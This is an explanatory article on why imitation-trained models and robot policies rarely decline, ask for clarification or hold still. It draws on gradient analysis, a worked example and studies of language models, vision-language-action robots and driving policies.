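# Declining, asking, voicing doubt and stopping: what imitation-trained models learn when demonstrations rarely show these acts

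## What imitation training does to acts it never shows

Imitation training builds a machine-learning model from records of people or programs doing a task. Each record, called a demonstration, might pair images from a car's cameras with the driver's steering, or a customer's question with an experienced agent's reply. Training makes the model more likely to produce the demonstrated action or text in the situation where it occurred. Engineers in robotics and driving call this behavior cloning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes it as learning a policy (a rule from what the system observes to what it does) from pairs of observations and actions. For language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A developer takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on example prompts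 and responses.

Imitation training works well for anything a person can demonstrate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a search agent that needed a round of SFT before its output was well-formed enough for later training to grade. It also notes that imitation misses what a person can only judge, since the model copies the expert's path without learning why it was good or what to do when a situation matches no example.

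Demonstrations rarely show some ordinary and useful acts. A pharmacist declines to fill a prescription that clashes with the customer's other medicine. A florist asks for the house number missing from an order. A passer-by gives directions but adds that she isn't sure the bridge is open. An electrician stops halfway through a job because the wall behind the socket is wet. Declining, asking, voicing doubt and stopping are the non-completion acts, which people do instead of completing the task as given. Each is right only when the situation contains a cue for it, such as the clashing medicine or the missing house number. People who collect demonstrations mostly want records of the job going well, so both the cue and the act tend to be rare in the data. Does training on such data make a model less likely to decline, ask, voice doubt or stop when the cue is there?

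### How an act goes missing

In the simplest case, nobody recorded the situation. If a team films a robot arm picking up cups, every recording has a cup on the table, and none covers an instruction to pick up a cup that isn't there. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) summarizes a well-known related problem in behavior cloning: the learner trains only on states the expert visited, so its own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar states and compound, and the DAgger method counters this by having the expert label the states the learner reaches.

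In other data, the cue for one of these acts is present, but the demonstrator carries on anyway. Natural Questions, a widely used collection of search queries with answers, contains many such cases. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, cite earlier work finding that over half of its questions are underspecified and have several plausible answers. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on which film is meant. A model trained on a single answer to each of these questions is trained to answer where asking for clarification would have been reasonable.

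A filter can also remove the act from the raw data. Developers often generate many candidate examples and keep those that pass some check. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes an agent that must decide, at each point, whether to ask another question or stop. The filter for its imitation data dropped every state in which all the sampled questions had missed. This removed the states that could have taught the agent that stopping was wrong, so nothing in its training data separated a hard state from a finished one. The filter still seems sensible, since the misses may reflect the sampler more than the state.

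Counting how often an act appears in the final dataset does not distinguish these cases, which differ in what the data contain about the cue. If nobody recorded the situation, the data contain no evidence about how to respond to it. If the demonstrator carried on despite the cue, the data contain direct evidence for the wrong response. If a filter removed the examples, someone may still have them.

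### The loss and its gradient

Suppose a model has to choose among a fixed set of acts. It gives each act $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When a demonstration shows act $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, which is small if the model already gave that act a high probability. (For a written response, the loss adds up this quantity over the response's tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.) Putting the softmax into the loss gives $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating by each score gives

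$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if the demonstration shows } k \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent updates each score by subtracting its gradient times the learning rate $\eta$. So the score of the demonstrated act goes up by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and the score of every other act $k$ goes down by $\eta p_k$.

Each training example lowers the score of an act the data never show, in proportion to the act's current probability. An act at 10% loses ten times as much score as an act at 1%, so the decline slows as the act gets rarer. The probability never reaches zero, because the softmax of any finite score is positive. Nothing in the loss marks the missing act as bad. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes this explicit by rewriting cross-entropy as if it were a reward, in which every token other than the demonstrated one gets exactly zero and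 loses probability only because the probabilities have to sum to one. A sensible clarifying question and a string of nonsense both get zero reward, but the question loses more score because it starts out more likely.

Suppose a fraction $f_k$ of many demonstrations of one situation show act $k$, and the model gives that act probability $p_k$. The average gradient on the act's score is $p_k - f_k$, so the push ends when the model's probability equals the act's share of the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence of this pull in both directions. Across four models, three surveys and a collection of programs, plain SFT moved the diversity of models' output toward that of the target data, whether the models started out too uniform or too scattered. On small datasets, training matches the model to the few responses that happen to be there, and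 *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that cross-entropy then encourages a model to ignore other plausible ones. If an act's share is zero, the push weakens as the act's probability falls but never ends.

### A worked example with two acts

In a simple example, a model has only two acts, complete and ask, and starts with a 10% probability of asking, or log-odds of about −2.2. It is trained at a learning rate of 0.1 on demonstrations that all show completing. The first demonstration lowers the score of asking by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 and raises the score of completing by the same amount, so the log-odds of asking fall by 0.02. After 500 demonstrations, the log-odds are about −4.7 and the probability of asking is about 0.9%. Each further demonstration then lowers the log-odds by only about 0.002.

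So far this is harmless, and perhaps even desirable. If nothing in these situations calls for a question, asking one a tenth of the time is a nuisance.

Suppose the model already responds to a cue that makes asking right, such as a missing address, and that this cue raises its log-odds of asking by 3.2. Before training, the log-odds with the cue present are −2.2 + 3.2 = 1.0, so the model asks about 73% of the time. None of the 500 demonstrations contains the cue, so training leaves the 3.2 unchanged. But training lowers the bias term, a constant added in every situation, from −2.2 to −4.7. With the cue present, the log-odds are now −1.5, and the model asks about 19% of the time.

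| Demonstrations of completing | Asks, no cue | Asks, cue present, shared bias | Asks, cue present, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 47% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 19% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 73% |

The last column shows the same model, except that the cued situation has its own parameters, so training on ordinary cases doesn't affect it. The data and the loss are identical in the two columns. Whether the model still asks after training depends entirely on how much the two situations share inside the model, which the loss formula doesn't specify.

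It also matters whether the demonstrator pressed on despite the cue. Suppose all 500 demonstrations contain the cue and the demonstrator completes the task anyway. Training now adjusts both the bias and the weight on the cue. Asking in the cued situation drops from 73% to about 0.5%, and the cue's weight drops from 3.2 to less than 0.1, so the missing address has almost no effect on what the model does. Restoring the bias to its old value, which would have fully repaired the earlier case, would do very little here.

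(All of this is arithmetic about a model with a handful of parameters. Asking isn't really one act for a language model, since there are countless ways to phrase a question, and a real network has no single bias term that an engineer could read off.)

### How far an update spreads in a real network

Which of the two columns do real networks resemble? Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, supply the right vocabulary for the question. They ask how one training step on a prompt $x_u$ changes the model's probabilities on some other prompt $x_o$, and show that, to first order, the change is a product of three terms and the learning rate:

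$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gradient from above, the model's prediction minus the demonstrated answer. $A$ depends only on the model's current probabilities on $x_o$. $K$ compares how the scores on the two prompts respond to a change in the parameters. If the same parameters determine both scores, $K$ is large and the update carries over. In the worked example, $K$ between the ordinary and the cued situation is 1 when they share a bias and 0 when they have separate parameters. A real network could be anywhere in between. If half of each update carried over, the 73% would fall to about 44%.

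Ren and Sutherland then measured how training on one response changes the probability of others. They fine-tuned small models of the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two common sets of assistant conversations. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the demonstrated response rose throughout. Rephrasings of that response, a worse response to the same prompt and even an unrelated English sentence also became slightly more probable at first, though training never showed them for that prompt, and became less probable only later. The probability of the demonstrated response with its words scrambled fell from the start.

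Their explanation uses the same $K$, applied to responses as well as prompts. Learning one good English reply raises the probability of similar responses, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one lowers the probability of everything else. The first effect is strong early on, but it weakens as the model approaches the demonstrated response and the gradient shrinks, and the second effect then dominates. Scrambled text resembles nothing in the data, so its probability only falls. The two-act example leaves out the effect of similarity, so a missing act may not decline from the first step. A polite clarifying question resembles a polite answer, and its probability may well rise for a while.

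Ren and Sutherland also found that when a response was the demonstration for one training prompt, its probability kept rising throughout training even for prompts it did not answer. They suggest this may be why SFT strengthens some kinds of made-up answers. By the same logic, a habit of completing tasks could spread to prompts where it is inappropriate, and so could a habit of declining if the data contain many refusals. However, they tracked the probability of particular sentences and did not count how often a model asked or declined.

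The closest real behavioral parallel to the worked example comes from Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description, which cut the average error from 35.3 to 16.4. They also gave the models queries unrelated to food, where the right response is to point that out. The models did so 98.8% of the time on average before fine-tuning, but only 22.6% of the time afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. Given the input "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model returned a carbohydrate value.

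That looks much more like the shared bias than like separate parameters, but it doesn't show that the lack of declining in the data caused it. The same training also cut the rate of replying in the language of the query from 77.3% to 1.9% on meal descriptions in other languages, so a general narrowing to one rigid output format may account for both changes. One could test this by training another set of models on the same meals in the same format, with a few non-food queries handled properly. Tang and colleagues aimed instead to recover the lost behavior without retraining. They gave the fine-tuned model's response to the base model and had the base model write the final answer, which brought the figure back to 98.0%.

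### When more than one response would have been fine

The worked example treats completing as right without the cue and asking as right with it, but often either would be acceptable. Given a vague request, one competent assistant states an assumption and goes ahead while another checks first, and the dataset records only the response of whichever one handled the request. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a mathematical version of this setting, in which questions can have many acceptable answers, each demonstration shows one, and the demonstrator is never wrong. They prove that maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, can still fail.

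Their simplest case has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two hypotheses about what is acceptable. One is that only 0 is ever acceptable, and the other is that both answers are. Suppose only 0 is acceptable. Every demonstration then shows 0, which fits both hypotheses. On questions from the training set, a likelihood maximizer copies the 0 it saw. On a new question it may answer 1, because following either hypothesis gives the same likelihood on the training data. If nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy can be close to zero however many demonstrations it had. Restricting the learner to policies that spread their probability evenly over the acceptable answers doesn't fix this, because real demonstrators prefer some acceptable answers to others.

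The learner succeeds if it keeps a weight on each hypothesis about which answers are acceptable and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. After each demonstration, it discards the hypotheses under which the demonstrated answer is wrong, then doubles the weight of any remaining hypothesis under which its own answer was wrong. With $N$ hypotheses, it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. In the two-answer case it makes none, because 0 is acceptable either way.

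The result shows that a likelihood maximizer may go wrong on new questions. A particular network may not, depending on the tendencies its architecture and pretraining give it. If every demonstration shows the task being completed, nobody can tell from the demonstrations alone whether asking would have been a mistake or was just something that demonstrator didn't do. Joshi and colleagues argue that we usually want a model to match the demonstrator's success rather than the demonstrator's habits, but cross-entropy training fits the habits. Training with rewards or with preferences between responses adds judgments about which responses are acceptable, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

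### Three outcomes behind the same failure

When a fine-tuned model completes a task where it should have asked a question first, the failure has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

A model that doesn't ask may never have learned to. Its base model didn't ask either, and the demonstrations gave it no examples to learn from. The robot policies in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) seem never to have learned to stay still, since they started to move on every instruction that named an absent object, even after training on examples of staying still. It would be wrong to say that imitation suppressed an act the model never had.

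Training may instead have overwritten an existing tendency. In that case, the base model asked when the cue was present, but the fine-tuned model doesn't, and it has also lost whatever the base model used internally to distinguish cued situations from ordinary ones.

Alternatively, the model may still detect the cue but not act on it. One can still find the distinction by examining the network's internal activity or by asking the model directly, but it no longer determines the output. In the shared-bias column, for example, the 3.2 is still present but is outweighed.

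A before-and-after test of behavior can separate the never-acquired case from the other two, but it can't tell those two apart. To go further, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The deleted expansions soon fell from half of what the models generated to almost none. Yet when a deleted expansion appeared in the *input*, the models still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones and predicted correctly from it. That ability also decayed, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

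The behavior and its internal representation decline for different reasons. In a simplified version of their model, the size of the first fine-tuning step equals an output's probability in the new data minus its probability in the old, which is the average gradient from above with its sign reversed. This difference drives the fast loss of behavior. The slow loss of the internal representation is consistent with random noise accumulating in the updates. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the behavior disappears but quadruples the time until the representation does.

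Luo and colleagues found the same order of events with natural language. After pretraining on English and French, a model fine-tuned on English alone stopped generating French well before its hundredth update. French text also became less probable early on even when it followed a French context, which fits the pattern of the shared bias. Until about the hundredth update, putting French back into the training data restored it immediately. After that, recovery was much worse. In tests of formatting habits with larger code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation between these two phases appeared only in some cases. Writing French also isn't quite a non-completion act, so applying these results to declining or asking is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

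Work on how models forget facts gives some support for a shared, reversible shift. Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) study models that seem to lose old facts while learning new ones, recover them as training on the new facts continues, and then lose them for good. They reproduce this in a minimal model of memory, where fine-tuning moves all the old representations in a common direction. This shift hides the old facts but keeps their arrangement relative to one another.

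Su and Cardie found that finished assistants can often detect an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification. They gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 generation. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked simply to answer, no model asked a clarifying question more than about 5% of the time. The gap is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4 identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. These assistants had also been through more than imitation training, and Su and Cardie did not test the models they were built from, so the gap could have arisen at any stage of training.

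## Robots that start moving when no task is given

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most start as a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate text to pictures, and then learn robot control from demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, write such a policy as $a_t = \pi(o_t, l)$. At each time step $t$, it receives an observation $o_t$ and returns an action $a_t$, while the instruction $l$ usually stays fixed throughout an episode. For a robot arm, the action is a short list of numbers that sets how far the gripper moves and turns and whether it opens or closes. Holding still is also an action, with the movement values set to zero and the gripper left as it is.

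The usual training data contain no example of a robot holding still because it has nothing to do. Each demonstration begins with a task instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, so every instruction comes with the motion that carries it out. Some teams also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move (no-ops) before training. That probably matters less than it seems, because a pause halfway through picking up a cup still happens under a valid instruction, so keeping it wouldn't show a robot waiting for an instruction.

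Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't teach a robot to stay still when it has no task, and the usual tests don't check whether it does. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open policy with 7 billion parameters, learned from about 970,000 demonstrations in 27 datasets. Its developers tested it on 17 tasks with one type of robot arm, and every task gave the robot something to complete. Wang and colleagues note that the dominant measure is still the share of episodes in which the robot completes the instructed task. A robot that does the wrong task scores zero on this measure, as does one that never moves.

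### Six policies and an empty instruction

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Minsu Jang and three colleagues measured what robots do when the instruction is missing. They used LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. All ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so the robot can do any of them from any starting position. The team ran every condition from the same 200 starting positions, 20 from each task's file, with the same random seeds. Only the instruction changed, so any difference between conditions comes from the text.

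After each policy step, the simulator checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete. Jang and colleagues counted an episode as a non-start only if the robot completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it began. They counted an unintended completion if the robot completed any task when the instruction had named none it could do. They also recorded how often the robot completed the designated task, the one whose file supplied the starting position.

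In a test of six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) from five model families, each checkpoint ran 200 episodes with an empty instruction. None held still in any episode.

| Checkpoint | Designated task done, original instruction | Any task done, empty instruction | Designated task done, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 9.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% | 6.5% |
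| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 3.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Five of the six robots completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5–94.0% of episodes. A standard evaluation would report the last column, which makes the robots look almost inactive. SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but its gripper went to the stove and touched it before anything else in 198 of 200 episodes. It was the weakest of the six on ordinary instructions, so its low completion rate may only reflect poorer skill.

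The checkpoints differed in which tasks they completed most often. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of the 200 episodes, while the team's GR00T mostly put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove. When the instruction was "do something" or the meaningless string "xxx", the most common tasks were the same as with the empty string, and five checkpoints completed about as many tasks overall. With "do something", SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 episodes, but its arm moved in all 153, typically by about 42 cm.

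These results come from one simulated kitchen and from policies tuned to this family of tasks. They also don't isolate the effect of deleting motionless steps. The documentation confirms that deletion for only the two GR00T checkpoints, and the other four checkpoints moved just as reliably.

### Instructions that nobody could carry out

An engineer can easily catch an empty instruction by blocking all motion until some text arrives. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded episodes that this would remove every unintended completion under the empty string but none under "do something" or "xxx". A misheard sentence or a fragment of nearby conversation would also get through.

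Impossible requests are harder to catch because they look like real ones. The team gave the two GR00T checkpoints instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", which name objects in the kitchen but actions the robot can't perform. Neither checkpoint held still in any of the 400 episodes. The team's version completed some other task in 61.0% of its episodes, and the official version did so in 73.0%. Given requests for absent objects, such as a banana or a refrigerator, the team's version completed some task 63.5% of the time.

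When given a valid instruction for a task other than the designated one, the same two checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. So the text strongly affected which task the robot did but had no measurable effect on whether it started.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) found similar persistence in more policies and more kinds of scene. They altered ordinary LIBERO instructions to contradict themselves, name an absent object, assume a false spatial relation or ask for something physically impossible. They ran the resulting 1,413 conflicts from five starting positions on eight policies, and paired each run with one that used the valid instruction, the same policy and the same starting position. The policies still completed the original task in 22.5–77.2% of runs with conflicting instructions, compared with 78.7–99.0% with valid ones. Completion averaged about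 70% for self-contradictory requests, 64% for absent objects and 47% for physical impossibilities.

The policies' movements suggest that they kept acting in the runs they failed, so stopping probably doesn't explain the drop in completion. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where the policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one. In those failed runs, the gripper still made on average 59–74% of its usual approach toward the original object, and the size of the robot's actions fell by only 13–37%. The team calls this failed persistence. Its measure of early movement also suggests persistence but is weaker evidence, since two paths that start at the same point can't diverge far in twenty steps. The runs also varied widely, and some failed runs departed sharply from the original task.

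(One could defend some of these completions. If someone asks for a mug and the table holds only a bowl, bringing the bowl may be a reasonable guess. But these policies output only movements, so the robot can't mention that it has guessed.)

### Why the instruction controls the task but not the start

Part of the reason may be that in many robot datasets, the image alone is enough to identify the task. If every scene with a closed drawer comes with the instruction to open it, a policy can do well without using the text. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a policy without the instructions. Across 24 tasks in RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that was given the instructions.

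They express the problem with conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ once the image $v$ is known. This quantity has an upper limit:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the image determines the instruction, it is zero, and the data contain no evidence that the text matters.

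That can't be the whole explanation for the robots that moved without a task. Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Goal, the kitchen that Jang and colleagues used, the policy without text succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with text. Ten tasks share that scene, so the image doesn't show which one to do. On the three LIBERO sets with one task per scene, the policy without text succeeded 86.0–99.6% of the time. Policies trained on LIBERO-Goal have to use the instruction, and the GR00T results show that they do.

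But a similar limit applies to a narrower question. Let $s$ record whether the robot sets out on a task at all. In the demonstrations it always does, so there is no uncertainty about $s$ and

$$I(\ell; s \mid v) \le H(s \mid v) = 0.$$

If every demonstration shows the robot starting a task, the instruction can carry plenty of information about which task to do but none about whether to start, so a policy that starts on every input fits the demonstrations perfectly. This inference goes beyond what Lian and colleagues argue, but it matches the behavior Jang and colleagues measured.

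These results fit the earlier interpretation that these policies never learned to hold still. The team tested six checkpoints, all already trained on demonstrations, and had no earlier version that held still and later lost the habit, so the experiment gives no evidence that training suppressed this behavior. The vision-language model inside a policy may well be able to say that a picture contains no banana, but nobody had trained these policies to turn that answer into a command to stay put.

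### Three attempts to keep the arm still

Jang and colleagues began with the simplest correction, putting the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. It never kept the robot from starting in any checkpoint, and it increased unintended completions in three of them. In SmolVLA, it cut success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies had learned to map text to tasks, and the extra sentence mostly changed which task they performed. Hou and colleagues saw a similar result when they prompted policies to check whether the request made sense. For π0-FAST, completion under conflicting instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, but success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points.

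The second correction was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the system runs the policy twice on the same image with the same random seed, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one, and measures the distance between the two sets of planned movements. If the distance is below a threshold, the instruction has made no real difference to the plan, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The team set the threshold separately for each checkpoint by running the original instructions repeatedly with different random seeds and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting distances.

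For the team's GR00T, the median distance was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a real instruction, so the threshold of 1.18 separated the two easily. The gate worked on five of the six checkpoints, keeping the arm still in at least 96% of episodes without a task and blocking at most 5% of real instructions. It failed on π0.5, where it let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0% of real instructions.

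The gate detects whether the text changes the robot's first movements, not whether the request makes sense. The team tested it on empty, neutral, nonsense and original instructions, but not on impossible ones. It also can't stop a robot partway through a task. By step 75 the arm has usually touched something, and after that the policy plans much the same movements whatever the instruction. At that point, 94.6% of pairs of different real instructions fell below the gate's threshold for the team's GR00T model, so a gate applied then would block valid tasks too.

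The third correction is the most useful for studying what imitation teaches because it changed the training data. The team fine-tuned a GR00T checkpoint on 200 demonstrations. Each training sample had a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and its target action set to zero movement. A control policy started from the same checkpoint and used the same demonstrations and settings, without the replacements. It appears in the table as "fine-tuned by the team".

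Three policies trained with the replacements, each using a different random seed, completed no task in 1,800 episodes when given the empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The control completed one in 60.5–63.0% of its episodes. On ordinary instructions, the three policies had success rates of 91.5–95.0%, compared with 92.5% for the control. A modest share of hold-still examples therefore taught the policies not to do tasks on these three inputs, without visibly reducing their success on ordinary instructions.

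Whether the arm stayed in place depended on the seed. Across these inputs and some neutral sentences absent from training, such as "the coffee is hot", the non-start rate was 87.5–100% for one seed, 1.0–57.0% for another and 25.0–81.0% for the third. A person standing next to the robot would want no drift at all, but the policies output tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. The typical drift was about 3 cm for the best seed and 4–8 cm for the others, so the 5 cm cutoff exaggerates the difference between seeds.

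The policies always started moving when asked for an absent object (a non-start rate of 0% for all three seeds), and they completed some task in 66–70% of episodes, about the same as the control's 63.5%. They moved because every hold-still example in training had text that didn't look like a task, and every sentence that looked like a task came with movement. Two rules fit those examples equally well: hold still when the text doesn't describe a task, or hold still when the robot can't do what the text describes. The policies learned the first, which doesn't require comparing the text with the scene. Language models that call software tools depend similarly on the cues in their training examples.

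### Putting the impossible request into the data

If the missing cue is the problem, training on requests that look valid but can't be carried out should help. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on such requests in *Do What?*, using 800 episodes for each of nine tasks from the RLBench simulator. About 20% of the episodes contained an absurd request, such as opening an elephant, and about 65% contained a plausible but wrong request in a tenth of their steps. For example, when asked to close a safe in a scene that had a jar instead, the policy had to reply that it saw no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar.

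A policy trained on both valid and false requests caught all of the plausible false requests in testing and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones. LLARVA, which has the same basic design but was trained only on valid requests, caught none. On valid requests, the first policy succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the noise. The first policy learned to decline and to ask without becoming noticeably worse at its tasks, though neither policy was very good at them.

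The comparison with LLARVA is less controlled than the one with GR00T. LLARVA's training data included no examples of objecting to a request, so its score of zero is unsurprising. LLARVA was also trained in two stages, while the new policy was trained in one. It's unclear how much the new policy relied on the image. None of the nine tasks involves closing a safe or opening a block, so the policy could have recognized such requests from the wording alone. A better test would use the same sentence in two scenes, one with the object it mentions and one without.

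Policies need separate training examples to learn to stop a task already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a LIBERO task, then handed control to a policy trained not to do that task. Some of these trained policies never turned on the stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but turned it on every time they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

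Liu and colleagues then took demonstrations of a forbidden task and replaced the action at every step with holding still, keeping the gripper as it was. They trained on these and normal demonstrations of the permitted tasks. After a takeover, completion of the forbidden task fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and the robot dropped nothing. When they trained on the permitted tasks alone, the policy still completed the forbidden tasks in 99.7% of episodes on one set of tasks and 100% on another. This control shows that the hold-still examples caused the drop, though the team used only one training seed.

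They also tried the reverse, training on the hold-still examples alone. Success on the permitted tasks dropped to zero on both sets. This is the shared-bias effect from the worked example in the opposite direction: without examples of when to act, holding still spread to everything. (Driving policies have a related problem, because their data show stopping too often.)

The forbidden task in this experiment always had the same instruction, so the policy only had to learn to hold still when given that instruction, at any stage of the task. It didn't have to judge whether the task was possible or sensible.

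### Deciding to ask before the robot moves

The decision to ask can also be made outside the policy. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans the next step in words and a separate controller carries it out. The planner needs no fine-tuning and no demonstrations of asking.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter serves as a score. Options that score above a threshold go on a shortlist. If the shortlist has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

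A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. The team collects a few hundred example situations, labels the correct option in each, and records one minus the probability the model gave that option. To include the correct option at least 85% of the time with 400 examples, the basic method sorts these numbers from low to high and takes the 341st as $\hat{q}$. An option stays on the shortlist if its probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If $\hat{q}$ were 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one would both pass the cutoff of 0.2, and the robot would ask. As long as new situations resemble the examples, the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the robot will then ask more often.

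In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the planner chose a correct step 62% of the time without help and 87% of the time with KnowNo, which asked for help in 67% of trials. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled these trials with ambiguous or risky requests, so KnowNo would probably ask less often in ordinary use. An instruction-tuned version of the same language model needed help equally often. These results are useful for system design, but they are weak evidence about whether imitation training changes a model's own tendency to ask, because a calibrated threshold determines when KnowNo asks.

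Even with help, the robot completed the task in only 76% of the kitchen trials, because a correct plan doesn't ensure correct movements. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the planner describes the scene accurately and that the controller can carry out each step it receives. If the controller is a VLA policy like the six Jang and colleagues tested, which start moving even when the instruction is empty, the system also needs something to hold the arm still while the robot waits for an answer.

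## Self-driving cars: recovery never shown, stopping shown too often

The robot arms that never held still had learned from demonstrations in which there was always a task to do. Driving logs, by contrast, contain plenty of stopping, which is a non-completion act, because cars spend a lot of time standing at lights and in queues. The logs lack recovery, which means steering back after the car has drifted out of position, because skilled drivers rarely drift. Recovery isn't a non-completion act, but it is missing for the same reason that declining and asking often are.

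### Small errors that take the car off the road

For a cloned driver, steering slightly too far left can be the first of the mistakes that compound in unfamiliar situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on this compounding error. Suppose a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the total cost $J$ satisfies

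$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and, in the worst case, ruins all the steps after it. A policy that has a 0.1% error rate and never recovers averages about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.1 and 0.2.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to imitate human driving in a kart racing game, where it could fall off the track. The controller fell just as often when they added more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly identical. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller trained to imitate it often got stuck right up against one, where it had no example to follow.

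### Having the expert label the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the team trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the team records every situation it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
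4. The team adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The team repeats steps 2–4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can share control in early rounds so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant situations. With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Since the plain clone didn't improve with more data, the gain came from where the team collected the labels.

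With enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on all the situations visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. So the method assumes an expert who can label every situation the learner reaches and recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

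Labeling can be awkward. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, used DAgger on a real car in parking lots. Their policy received a coarse map of free and blocked space, which was sometimes wrong. The map could have misled the expert, so the expert instead chose a target point on the camera image, with the free space tinted green.

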